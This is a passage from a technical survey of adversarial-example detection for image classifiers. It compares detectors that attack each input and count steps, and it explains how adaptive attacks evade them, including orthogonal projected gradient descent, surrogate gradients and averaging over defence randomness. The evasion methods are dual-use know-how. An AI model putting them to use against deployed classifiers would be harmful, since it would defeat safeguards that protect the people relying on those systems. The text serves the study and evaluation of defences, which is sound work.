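|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet, 99.1% | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.992 | – | 1.000 |
| MNIST, second LeNet, 98.3% | 0.988 | – | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network, 80.3% | 0.712 | 0.864 | 0.955 | – | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet, 90.5% | 0.899 | – | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network, 96.2% | 0.998 | – | 0.996 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
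| ImageNet, ResNet-101, 77.4% | 0.976 | – | 0.981 | 0.979 | 0.973 |

These results are better than those of most earlier detectors under the same conditions. BIM beat both the density detector of Feinman and colleagues and local intrinsic dimensionality in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was FGSM on the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, where local intrinsic dimensionality reached 0.789. BIM also beat the model mutation detector of Wang and colleagues in all nine comparisons.

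The extended version reports detection rates for the ensembles together with their false positive rates.

| Dataset and rule | False positives | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nearest neighbours | 1.9% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, z-score | 5.2% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | 7.6% | 82.9% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
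| CIFAR-10, z-score | 9.8% | 70.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 10.8% | 90.0% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 94.4% |
| ImageNet, z-score | 11.8% | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour ensemble did better than the z-score ensemble, but it had stored examples from the same attacks used in the test. The z-score results better indicate how the detector would handle an unfamiliar attack. With either rule, the detector rejected about one in nine natural ImageNet photographs, which would be too many for most uses.

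To compare the number of queries each detector makes to the model, Zhao and colleagues set its threshold to accept about as many natural inputs as model mutation testing did, which was 89.7% on MNIST but only 74.0% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet detector had no mutation testing baseline to match and accepted 89.6%. The table shows the average number of queries per image.

| Dataset and detector | Queries, adversarial | Queries, natural | Adversarial examples rejected |
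|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model mutation | 66 | 463 | 96.4% |
| MNIST, BIM | 16 | 148 | 99.8% |
| MNIST, boundary attack | 92 | 319 | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, model mutation | 67 | 376 | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, BIM | 14 | 65 | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 6 | 33 | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary attack | 252 | 744 | 87.7% |
| ImageNet, BIM | 1 | 4 | 95.2% |

In the extended version, BIM took 16 milliseconds per step on CIFAR-10, so 65 steps took about one second. CLEVER took 1,150 seconds. The boundary attack was the slowest and least accurate option on CIFAR-10, but it suits a defender without access to the model's gradients.

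Natural inputs take the longest to check because the attack needs more steps to change their label. Zhao and colleagues suggest stopping the attack once an input has passed the threshold, since the detector will accept it anyway. For BIM on CIFAR-10, this would limit the search to 35 steps without changing any decisions.

On ImageNet, the detector was fast because each step was large compared with the distance needed to change an image's label. Adversarial examples changed label after one step on average and natural images after four, with the threshold at two. With so few steps, the count measures robustness only coarsely.

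### Why FGSM examples are the hardest to detect

The weakest result is the AUROC of 0.712 for FGSM on the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's low test accuracy of 80.3%. They argue that most natural images are easy to attack on such a poor model, so attacking them takes about as much effort as attacking FGSM examples. They expected a better model or adversarial training to help.

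This can't be the whole explanation. Every attack in that row of the table was tested on the same network, yet the AUROC for Carlini–Wagner examples was 0.998. If natural images had been too easy to attack, these examples should have been hard to detect as well.

The attacks differ in how far past the boundary they go. FGSM changed pixels by 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 brightness scale, even when a much smaller change would have been enough. BIM had the same overall limit but moved in steps of 0.005. Zhao and colleagues used the version that stops as soon as the label changes, so it could overshoot by at most one step. BIM's examples had a much lower average CLEVER estimate than FGSM's, and the detector's AUROC was 0.864 for BIM and 0.712 for FGSM.

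The other two attacks fit the same pattern. From highest to lowest CLEVER estimate, the four attacks are FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini–Wagner, and the AUROC rises in that order. Four attacks on one network are limited evidence, but they suggest that overshoot contributed substantially to the poor result.

The model also affects detection. On GoogLeNet, which is more accurate, FGSM with the same step of 0.05 gave an AUROC of 0.899. The two networks also have different architectures, so accuracy may not be the only cause. On MNIST, the FGSM step was six times as large, at 0.3, but the AUROC was 0.992 because natural digits were so far from the boundary. Detection seems to depend on how large the overshoot is relative to the usual distance between natural inputs and the boundary.

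The ImageNet model was even less accurate, at 77.4%, and its AUROC for FGSM was 0.976. But that test used an L2 version of FGSM with a different step size, so it can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the attack.

Changing the settings of a minimum-norm attack may also make its examples harder to detect. For Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.918 on GoogLeNet, lower than on the less accurate 12-layer network. The attack on GoogLeNet gave misclassification 30 times as much weight relative to distortion as the attack on the 12-layer network did. This could have pushed the examples farther past the decision boundary, but Zhao and colleagues did not report robustness estimates for them.

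In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) independently tested Attack as Defense on CIFAR-10 with BIM and the z-score rule, and found the same weakness. It detected 99.7% of BIM examples and 99.6% of Carlini–Wagner examples, but only 81.2% of FGSM examples. It also rejected 13.4% of natural images.

Zhao and colleagues did not report results for the version of BIM that continues for a fixed number of steps after the label changes. That version reversed the direction of the uncertainty measure used by Feinman and colleagues, and running it would have directly tested whether overshoot defeats this detector too.

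### A proof for one kind of attack

Other researchers had already tried detecting attacks with a second attack, usually called a counter-attack. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (Rottmann, Maag and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to earlier experiments called "adv⁻¹" and "undercover attack". The first measured how far the counter-attack moved the input, and the second how far it moved the model's output probabilities. Rottmann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a counter-attack can separate natural inputs from Carlini–Wagner examples perfectly in the limit.

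They consider the Carlini–Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ and no particular target class. Starting from a natural input $x_0$ with label $y$, it minimises

$$F(x) = \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + a \cdot \max\big(f_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x),\; 0\big).$$

The second term is a penalty, weighted by $a$, that applies only while the model still prefers the original class.

Inside the wrong class, the penalty is zero, so only the distance to $x_0$ remains in the objective. Moving towards $x_0$ always reduces this distance, so the attack cannot converge to a point inside the wrong class. If the attack succeeds and converges, its limit $x^*$ must therefore lie on the decision boundary.

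The counter-attack starts from $x_k$, the point that the first attack has reached after $k$ steps. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which divide the input space into a finite number of regions and are linear within each one. Close enough to $x^*$, the counter-attack's penalty pulls it back towards the boundary there. With small enough steps and a large enough penalty, it stays near $x^*$ until it crosses. If it crosses at $x'$, then

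$$\|x' - x_k\|_2 \le 8\,\|x_k - x^*\|_2.$$

As the first attack runs longer, $x_k$ approaches $x^*$ and the right-hand side goes to zero. A natural input almost never lies exactly on the boundary, so its distance stays above zero. The AUROC from comparing these distances therefore approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

The proof assumes that natural inputs do not lie on the boundary, but not that training pushes them away from it, so the findings of Mickisch and colleagues do not affect it. However, it does not establish how many steps are enough. If a natural input is 0.001 from the boundary, the detector may confuse it with an adversarial example until the attack has come much closer to the boundary than that.

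It also assumes that the first attack is meant to reach the boundary, which is false when the attacker sets $\kappa$ above zero. Rottmann and colleagues left this case for future work and did not claim that their detector was impossible to evade. They noted that counter-attacks usually detect strong attacks, which succeed reliably with tiny changes, better than weaker ones, and the results for FGSM fit this.

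They tested the theory on a small two-dimensional problem where they could check its conditions, using a network with eight hidden neurons. With enough steps, the counter-attack separated attacked and natural points perfectly. They then used the standard attack settings on images, where they could not check the conditions. When both attacks used L2, the AUROC was 99.13% on CIFAR-10 and 96.04% on ImageNet. Across all combinations of three distance measures, it ranged from 89.23% to 99.73%.

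AttackDist, a related detector, also uses the size of the second perturbation as its score. According to Morimoto and colleagues, it assumes that an attack's perturbation is close to the smallest possible one, and that the smallest possible one leaves the input near the boundary. Measuring distance avoids the coarse counts that Attack as Defense had on ImageNet, but the detector still depends on the attacker keeping the change small.

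### Recovering the original label

A counter-attack often restores the label the input had before the first attack. In the L2 tests by Rottmann and colleagues, it did so for 4,997 of 5,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images and 486 of 500 ImageNet images.

Morimoto and colleagues turned this into a method for correcting labels. After a separate detector flags an input as adversarial, their method attacks the input until its label changes, then outputs the new label. This could be useful when refusing to answer is dangerous, for example if a self-driving car needs to recognise an altered stop sign.

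They tested it on 1,000 adversarial examples for each combination of dataset and attack, all made from images that the model had classified correctly. When any wrong class counted as a success for the original attack, the method recovered the correct label in more than 90% of cases for each of the seven attacks on each of the three image datasets.

Very small changes were usually enough to change an adversarial image's label again. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack moved images by an average L2 distance of 0.157, and a BIM counter-attack then needed only 0.0005. Images from a local search attack, which does not use gradients, needed 0.0305, about 60 times as much. This again shows that attacks differ in how close to the boundary they stop.

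Attacks aimed at a particular class were harder to undo, especially with FGSM. On CIFAR-10, the method corrected 95.7% of FGSM examples aimed at the model's second-choice class, 27.0% of those aimed at its third choice and 12.2% of those aimed at its fifth. The average perturbation grew from 1.06 for the second choice to 9.18 for the fifth. Morimoto and colleagues showed cases in which a third class lay between the wrong class and the original one, so the counter-attack ended in that third class. The method still corrected about 85% to 88% of Carlini–Wagner examples aimed at the fifth choice, which involved far smaller changes.

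When combined with Attack as Defense, the method was also subject to the detector's errors. With BIM as the detector's attack and DeepFool for the correction, the combination correctly labelled 63.9% of FGSM examples and 99.1% of Carlini–Wagner examples on CIFAR-10.

False positives also become more harmful. The detector wrongly rejected 13.4% of natural images, and attacking these images replaced a correct label with a wrong one, whereas a detector that only rejects inputs would have given no answer.

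### Inputs that are unusually robust

The extended version of Attack as Defense applies the same idea to mislabelled and backdoored inputs. A mislabelled input is one that a person labelled incorrectly in a dataset. A backdoored input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern. An attacker has tampered with the model's training so that the model associates this trigger with a chosen class.

When Zhao and colleagues treated the assigned labels of mislabelled MNIST digits as correct, the average CLEVER estimate was 0.0005, compared with 0.0069 for normal digits. These values are on a different scale from the 2021 estimates, so they can only be compared with each other. Much of the difference is built into the measure, because an input needs no change to leave its assigned class if the model already puts it in another. When they used the model's own label instead, the average for mislabelled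 digits was 0.0070, almost the same as for normal digits.

On a model with a backdoor, backdoored digits had an average robustness of 0.0200, compared with 0.0098 for normal digits. Zhao and colleagues explain that the trigger has to work on many different images, so training makes the model respond to it very strongly.

They therefore reversed the rule for these inputs and treated unusually high robustness as suspicious. Running an attack until it succeeded would have taken too long, so they stopped after two steps and measured the largest activation in one of the network's hidden layers. The detector rejects the input if that value exceeds a threshold set on normal images. The original rule, which rejects only inputs that are easy to attack, would tend to accept backdoored inputs even though the model mislabels them.

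## Attacking the input and rejecting it when the attack is hard

Two years before Attack as Defense, Yu and colleagues published a detector that also attacks every input but applies the opposite rule, rejecting an input if the attack takes too many steps. The weakness in their subtitle, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, is the presence of adversarial examples around natural images, which they used as evidence that nobody had altered the image.

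### Near a boundary but stable under noise

The detector is based on the assumptions that random noise rarely changes the model's label for a natural image and that a gradient-based search quickly finds a small change that does. Yu and colleagues called this combination "almost paradoxical". They based the second assumption on theoretical work arguing that, in high-dimensional spaces, most natural images lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier.

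Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed that ordinary geometry can explain it. Suppose the boundary is flat and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. If the model mislabels a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies, the L2 distance from the image to the boundary is

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

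where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1% of copies mislabelled, the boundary is only 0.23 away. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same noise moves the image by about $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$. Almost all of that movement runs parallel to the boundary, so the label usually stays the same.

Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks by comparing how much noise the networks tolerated on each image with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images fitted the flat-boundary formula well. For one photograph of a panda, noise that moved the image by about 31.4 produced the label "miniature poodle" only 0.1% of the time, while an attack found a different wrong label at a distance of 0.024.

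The formula depends only on where an image lies, so a tampered image 0.23 past a flat boundary would have both properties too. The detector therefore relies on attacks leaving images somewhere else. There is evidence that they often do. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measured how much noise an image could take while at least 70% of its noisy copies kept its label. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial examples tolerated significantly less noise than natural images.

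### Three tests for each input

The first test, C1, measures how much the model's class probabilities $p$ change when noise $\eta$ is added to the image:

$$\Delta(x) = \|p(x) - p(x+\eta)\|_1, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Yu and colleagues chose $\sigma$ so that the noise barely affected predictions on natural images, which gave 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

The second criterion, C2, counts the PGD steps needed to change the label. It has two versions. C2t is targeted and counts the steps $K_t$ needed to reach one chosen class. C2u is untargeted and counts the steps $K_u$ needed to reach any class other than the current one. The detector rejects the input if

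$$\Delta(x) > \tau_1 \quad\text{or}\quad K_t(x) > \tau_2 \quad\text{or}\quad K_u(x) > \tau_3.$$

On ImageNet, the search could take up to 200 steps for C2t and 1,000 for C2u, and could not change any pixel by more than 0.03.

### The claimed conflict between the tests

An ordinary attack leaves the image just past the boundary, where noise easily restores the original label, so C1 detects it. An attacker who knows about C1 can look for an image that keeps its wrong label when noise is added. Yu and colleagues argued that this pushes the image deep into the wrong class, where C2 detects it because it is far from a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues note that an earlier defence used only a related noise test, and that C2 would have stopped the attack that broke it.

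To test the argument, Yu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs while trying to evade only C1. After about 100 steps, the values of $\Delta$ began to overlap with those of natural images, and $K_t$ began to rise above its natural level. By step 400, the ranges of $K_t$ for natural and tampered images barely overlapped, but these ranges covered only the middle 40% of each group.

The experiment shows a trade-off along the path of one attack, but it does not rule out images that pass both tests. If the boundary is flat and the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$, noise changes the label of a point 0.01 past the boundary 46% of the time. At a distance of 0.6 it almost never does, but crossing back takes about 60 steps of 0.01. At 0.23, noise changes the label 1% of the time and crossing back takes about 23 steps, the same as for a natural image at that distance on the other side.

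Real decision boundaries may leave less room for such points. Roth and colleagues found that PGD examples on CIFAR-10 lie in narrow cones and are surrounded by the original class in most directions, but an attacker needs only one suitable point for each image.

### The attack in the original evaluation

Yu and colleagues also designed an attack against the full detector. It minimises a loss with four parts:

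$$L^* = \lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

The first part makes the model choose the attacker's target class $t$. It pushes the model's output towards the original probabilities with those of $t$ and the true class swapped. Yu and colleagues chose this over pushing the probability of $t$ to 100% because extreme probabilities change more under noise, which makes C1 easier to fail. The second part is the average of $\Delta$ over random noise, so lowering it helps the image pass C1.

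The last two parts address C2. A step count only takes whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient. The attack instead simulates a single step of the defender's search. If $\ell_c(x)$ is the model's cross-entropy loss for class $c$, which falls as the probability of $c$ rises, and $\alpha$ is the step size, then

$$L_3 = \mathbb{E}_{c \ne t}\big[\ell_c\big(x' - \alpha \nabla \ell_c(x')\big)\big], \qquad L_4 = -\,\ell_t\big(x' + \alpha \nabla \ell_t(x')\big).$$

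Lowering $L_3$ makes one step towards a random class nearly reach it, as C2t requires, and lowering $L_4$ makes one step away from $t$ nearly leave it, as C2u requires. The weight $\lambda$ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, which was enough for the attack to fool the classifier almost every time.

Yu and colleagues optimised $L_3$ and $L_4$ with surrogate gradients, which replace a step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth stand-in. A conference reviewer objected that both terms could be differentiated directly. Yu and colleagues then added a test that did so, which took 31 seconds per image instead of 14. Direct differentiation made one of the six attack settings clearly stronger, but it did not reduce the lowest detection rate.

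### Detection rates and running times

The main experiment used a ResNet-101 network on ImageNet and an L-infinity epsilon of 0.1, which often left visible distortion. Yu and colleagues ran the attack with PGD's cross-entropy loss and with the Carlini–Wagner loss, each at three learning rates, which control how far the attack moves at each step. The table shows the detection rates for each detection test alone and for all three tests combined, with thresholds always set to reject 20% of natural images.

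| Attack and learning rate | C1 | C2t | C2u | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

At a 20% false positive rate, where it rejected one in five natural photographs, the combined detector caught 49.0% of attacks in the worst case and still missed about half. At a 10% false positive rate, it caught 26.4% in the worst case. Both results were better than rejecting images at random, which would have caught 20% and 10%. Feature squeezing, which Yu and colleagues attacked in a similar way, caught almost none.

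The results for individual tests fit the claimed conflict. At low learning rates, the attack left images sensitive to noise, and C1 caught many of them. At higher rates, the attack mostly evaded C1, but C2t caught more images. C2u contributed little here, but Yu and colleagues kept it because it was crucial against untargeted attacks. Against those attacks, the combined detector's worst-case detection rate was 53.8% at a 20% false positive rate.

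Results on a second ImageNet model, Inception-v3, were similar, with a worst case of 46.8%. Reducing epsilon to 0.03 raised the worst case on ResNet-101 to 57.1%. Attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector did much worse. At an epsilon of 0.03, the detector caught at least 97.6% of their attacks while rejecting 5% of natural images.

On CIFAR-10, the worst case fell to 37.4% at a 20% false positive rate and 18.7% at 10%. Yu and colleagues said the dataset violated both their assumptions. The CIFAR-10 model tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet model, and they expected natural images to lie farther from the boundary because CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixels. They recommended using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

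Checking a natural image took about five seconds, nearly all of it on C2u. C1 took about a tenth of a second or less. The table shows the average time per image for the two versions of C2.

| Dataset and test | Natural | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, C2t | 0.40 s | 1.06 s | 3.46 s |
| ImageNet, C2u | 4.51 s | 0.14 s | 0.24 s |
| CIFAR-10, C2t | 0.38 s | 0.13 s | 0.27 s |
| CIFAR-10, C2u | 5.23 s | 0.06 s | 9.63 s |

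### How the defence broke

Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could minimise all four parts of the loss at once. Only the first part had an adjustable weight, and they suspected it dominated the other three. They also thought Yu and colleagues had misused surrogate gradients, which work only when the original function is already almost differentiable.

An ablation by Yu and colleagues supports the first suspicion. At the highest learning rate, removing $L_3$ and $L_4$, the loss terms meant to evade C2, made the Carlini–Wagner attack stronger. At a 10% false positive rate, the detector caught 30.4% of these simpler attacks and 60.1% of those using the full loss. If the optimiser is working well, adding terms aimed at the detector should not make an attack easier to detect.

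Another warning sign was the gap between the two attack losses. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, at an epsilon of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and more than 32% with the Carlini–Wagner loss. The usual difference is a few percentage points. In the code, they found that PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign.

The missing sign matters because the size of the cross-entropy loss's gradient can be close to 1 when the model gives two classes similar probabilities and below $10^{-5}$ when the model is confident. PGD with the sign moves every pixel by the same amount in both cases, but without it the attack barely changes a confidently classified image. The gradients of the Carlini–Wagner loss vary much less in size, so the missing sign weakened the attack less with that loss.

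The detector's step counter also left out the sign of the gradient, so its count depended on the model's confidence as well as the distance to the boundary. With the step size of 0.2 that Yu and colleagues used for C2u, a gradient of $10^{-5}$ moves a pixel by 0.000002. If the gradient stayed that small, 1,000 steps would change the pixel by only 0.002, and the image would seem far from the boundary even if it wasn't. Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that the omission was deliberate. Tramèr and colleagues thought the defence would probably have worked better with the sign, but left the question open.

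Their own attack dropped the four-part loss. It started with an adversarial example that the model misclassified confidently, then searched along the straight line back to the original image for a point that passed both criteria. If the search failed, they tried again from a new adversarial example. With the same epsilon as the original evaluation, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

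The search succeeded because the tests did not completely conflict. Natural images vary widely in both noise sensitivity and step count, so thresholds loose enough to accept most of them also accept some tampered images. However, *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that a later detector based on a different property remained effective against the same attack.

### Opposite rules for the same measurement

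Attack as Defense and C2 both count the steps of an attack, but they draw opposite conclusions from the result.

| | Attack as Defense | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious result | Few steps | Many steps |
| Assumed position of natural inputs | Far from the boundary | Close to the boundary |
| Attacker in the main tests | Unaware of the detector | Trying to evade the detector |
| Class the defender's attack aims for | Any other class, or the second choice | Any other class, and one chosen class |
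| Size of each BIM or PGD step | Fixed | Depends on the gradient |

Much of the difference comes from the attacks used. Zhao and colleagues mainly tested attacks that ignored the detector, and many of these stopped just past the boundary. C2 targets attackers who push their examples further past the boundary to resist noise. When Yu and colleagues used an attack that ignored C1, its examples stayed so close to the boundary that C2t could not distinguish them from natural images.

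The same attack can produce adversarial examples that are easy or hard to attack again, depending on its settings. Zhao and colleagues varied $\kappa$, the Carlini–Wagner setting that controls how confidently the model must misclassify the example. On CIFAR-10, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 6 increased the average number of steps needed to attack the example again from 1.37 to 24.47. The average L2 distortion doubled, from 0.41 to 0.82.

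The defender's choice of target class also matters, because an image just past the decision boundary may still be far from a randomly chosen class. On MNIST, the average CLEVER estimate was about 8,900 times as large for natural digits as for Carlini–Wagner examples when any change of label counted, but only 28 times as large when the target was the class the model ranked fifth.

Both patterns appear in the running times that Yu and colleagues reported. On ImageNet, tampered images took longer than natural ones under C2t but far less time under C2u. The detection rates for C2u agree with this, since the threshold that rejected 20% of natural images rejected at most 0.2% of PGD examples. The tampered images generally took fewer steps, so a low step count would have been a better warning sign than a high one. The fourth part of the attack's loss was meant to produce this result. On CIFAR-10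 under C2u, PGD examples took much less time than natural images, while Carlini–Wagner examples took nearly twice as long as natural images.

Models also differ in how close natural images are to the boundary. A second reviewer of the paper by Yu and colleagues asked whether natural images are close to it in every classifier. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the average distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10, so a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

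Neither rule fits Roth and colleagues' CIFAR-10 measurements well, because their PGD examples were only slightly farther from the boundary than natural images were. On the straight line from a natural image to its PGD example, the label changed 43% of the way on average, so the attack had continued well past the boundary.

Detection for text classifiers also depends on when the attack stops. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that replace words or characters and normally stop as soon as the label changes. They found that two leading detectors "identify examples near the decision boundaries, instead of adversarial examples". When the attacks continued until the model was confident in the wrong label, both detectors fell below the paper's random-guessing baseline on F1, a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms. One detector's AUROC was still 72.6% or higher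 in the reported settings, so its scores still partly separated adversarial text from clean text. Human raters found that the longer attacks preserved the meaning of the text almost as well as those that stopped when the label changed.

The number of steps an attack needs therefore indicates roughly where an input lies relative to the boundary, and an attacker can choose that position. Rejecting both unusually low and unusually high counts may not prevent this. The detector by Yu and colleagues does nearly the same thing, with C1 rejecting images too near the boundary and C2 rejecting those too far away, and Tramèr and colleagues evaded it by finding images in between.

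C2 also rejects images at which the model is locally robust. An image passes C2 only if the defender's attack finds a different label, which proves that the model is not locally robust there at a radius of 0.03. If the model were locally robust at an image with a radius of 0.1, the epsilon in these tests, the image could not be an adversarial example. C2 would still reject it because the defender's attack would fail at every step, whereas Attack as Defense would accept it.

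## How an attacker who knows the detector gets past it

An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool it and the classifier with the same point. Starting from a natural input $x$ with true class $y$, the attacker needs an $x'$ that satisfies three conditions:

$$\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y, \qquad s(x') \le \tau$$

Here $s$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ its rejection threshold.

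Suppose a detector on the line rejects any input that takes fewer than 10 steps to attack. It rejects the tampered input at 0.01, which takes 2 steps. If the attacker moves the input further, to 0.15, it takes 16 steps to attack and the detector accepts it. The model still labels it B.

The longer move uses more of the change the attacker is allowed. From the natural input at −0.3, the nearest point that passes the detector is 0.09, a distance of 0.39. That is more than the epsilon of 0.31, so the detector protects this input. It doesn't protect a natural input at −0.15, because the attacker can move it to 0.15, a change of 0.30. How well the detector works in practice depends on how often real models have an adversarial example within epsilon of a natural input that also passes the detector.

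### Fooling two networks at once

Gradient descent handles a distance limit easily but cannot directly enforce a condition such as "the model must mislabel this image". PGD avoids the problem by making misclassification the objective and keeping only the distance limit as a constraint. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) points out that this no longer works with a detector, because the attack must now meet two difficult conditions, fooling the model and evading the detector, and only one can become the objective.

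Attackers usually combine the two in a joint loss:

$$L(x') + \lambda\, s(x')$$

Here $L$ is low when the model outputs the attacker's target class $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the detector gets. The attacker doesn't know in advance which $\lambda$ will work, and a value that works late in the search may not work early on. In a common failure, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste, the attack uses up its budget lowering the suspicion score far below the threshold while the model still gives the correct label.

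The selective attack works on one goal at a time. Each step lowers $L$ while the model's label is not $t$, and lowers $s$ once it is. This avoids unnecessary steps, but the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step towards one goal can undo the last step towards the other.

The orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. For a step on the classifier, it replaces $\nabla L$ with

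$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|_2^2}\,\nabla s.$$

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with $\nabla L = (3, 4)$ and $\nabla s = (-1, 0)$. An ordinary step in the direction $(-3, -4)$ lowers $L$ but raises the suspicion score. The formula gives $(0, 4)$, and a small step in the direction $(0, -4)$ still lowers $L$ while leaving the suspicion score almost unchanged. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the step would be zero.

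Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four published detectors:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier to respond to planted patterns, then looks for the resulting activations in attacked images.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's hidden activations.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that has a transformed decision boundary. Like Attack as Defense, it assumes that labels are easier to change at adversarial examples than at natural inputs.
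- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

The table shows how often attacks with an L-infinity epsilon of 0.01 fooled both the classifier and the detector when the detector's false positive rate was 5%.

| Detector and dataset | Original evaluation | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis, CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83.0% | 37.4% |
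| Sensitivity Inconsistency, CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis, ImageNet | 3% | – | 98.8% |

With epsilon at 0.031, about 8/255, all the attacks Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. They also made the task harder than necessary by requiring the classifier to output a randomly chosen wrong class. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the others, because they rebuilt that detector with a different final classifier and tested only the simpler of its two sets of features. The orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one on Dense Layer Analysis, and they advise against applying it to new defences without adapting it.

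Some detectors keep part of their robustness under a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence with one adversarially trained detector per class, in which only the detector for the predicted class decides whether to reject. The original attack tried to raise the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors, so it wasted effort on detectors that did not affect the decision. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% at a 5% false positive rate. For a version that used the detectors as the classifier, it fell from 55% to 37%. They thought a much larger drop was unlikely, although 37% was below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

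### Attacking steps that have no useful gradient

All these attacks need gradients, but many defences include a step such as rounding, whose output stays flat and then jumps, so it provides no useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general attack on such defences that uses surrogate gradients. The attack runs the real defence to get the output, but replaces that step with a smooth function when it computes the gradient.

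Suppose a defence cleans an image with a function $q$ before classifying it. If $q$ changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat it as if it changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = q(x)}$$

The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function to compute the output as well as the gradient made the attack much weaker or useless.

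Randomness is a different obstacle, because a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages over $n$ draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$ at every step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r[L(x, r)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(x, r_i)$$

Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of averaging over a defence's randomness on ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and then reconstructs the image. Surrogate gradients alone reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 35%, and averaging over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%. Another randomised defence was tested by its designers, who ran several separate attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues considered this ineffective because averaging the results of failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one.

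### How a weak defence can look strong

A defence that breaks the attacker's gradients can seem robust without moving the decision boundary further from the input. Suppose the model on the line first rounds its input to the nearest 0.1. Its output is then flat almost everywhere, so a gradient attack starting at −0.3 gets no direction and never moves. In a test with that attack alone, the model would appear perfectly robust. But any input just above −0.05 rounds to 0, which the model labels B. The boundary is now 0.25 away instead of 0.3, so the defence has made this input slightly easier to attack.

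Athalye and colleagues call this effect obfuscated gradients and distinguish three causes. Gradients can be missing or incorrect, as with rounding, they can vary randomly, or they can become extremely small or large when a defence runs many computations in sequence. Of nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed to withstand attackers with full access, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partially. The seven included the local intrinsic dimensionality detector of Ma and colleagues, where their attack reduced accuracy to 5%. Adversarial training was not among the seven, and the attacks did not invalidate its claims.

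They list several signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
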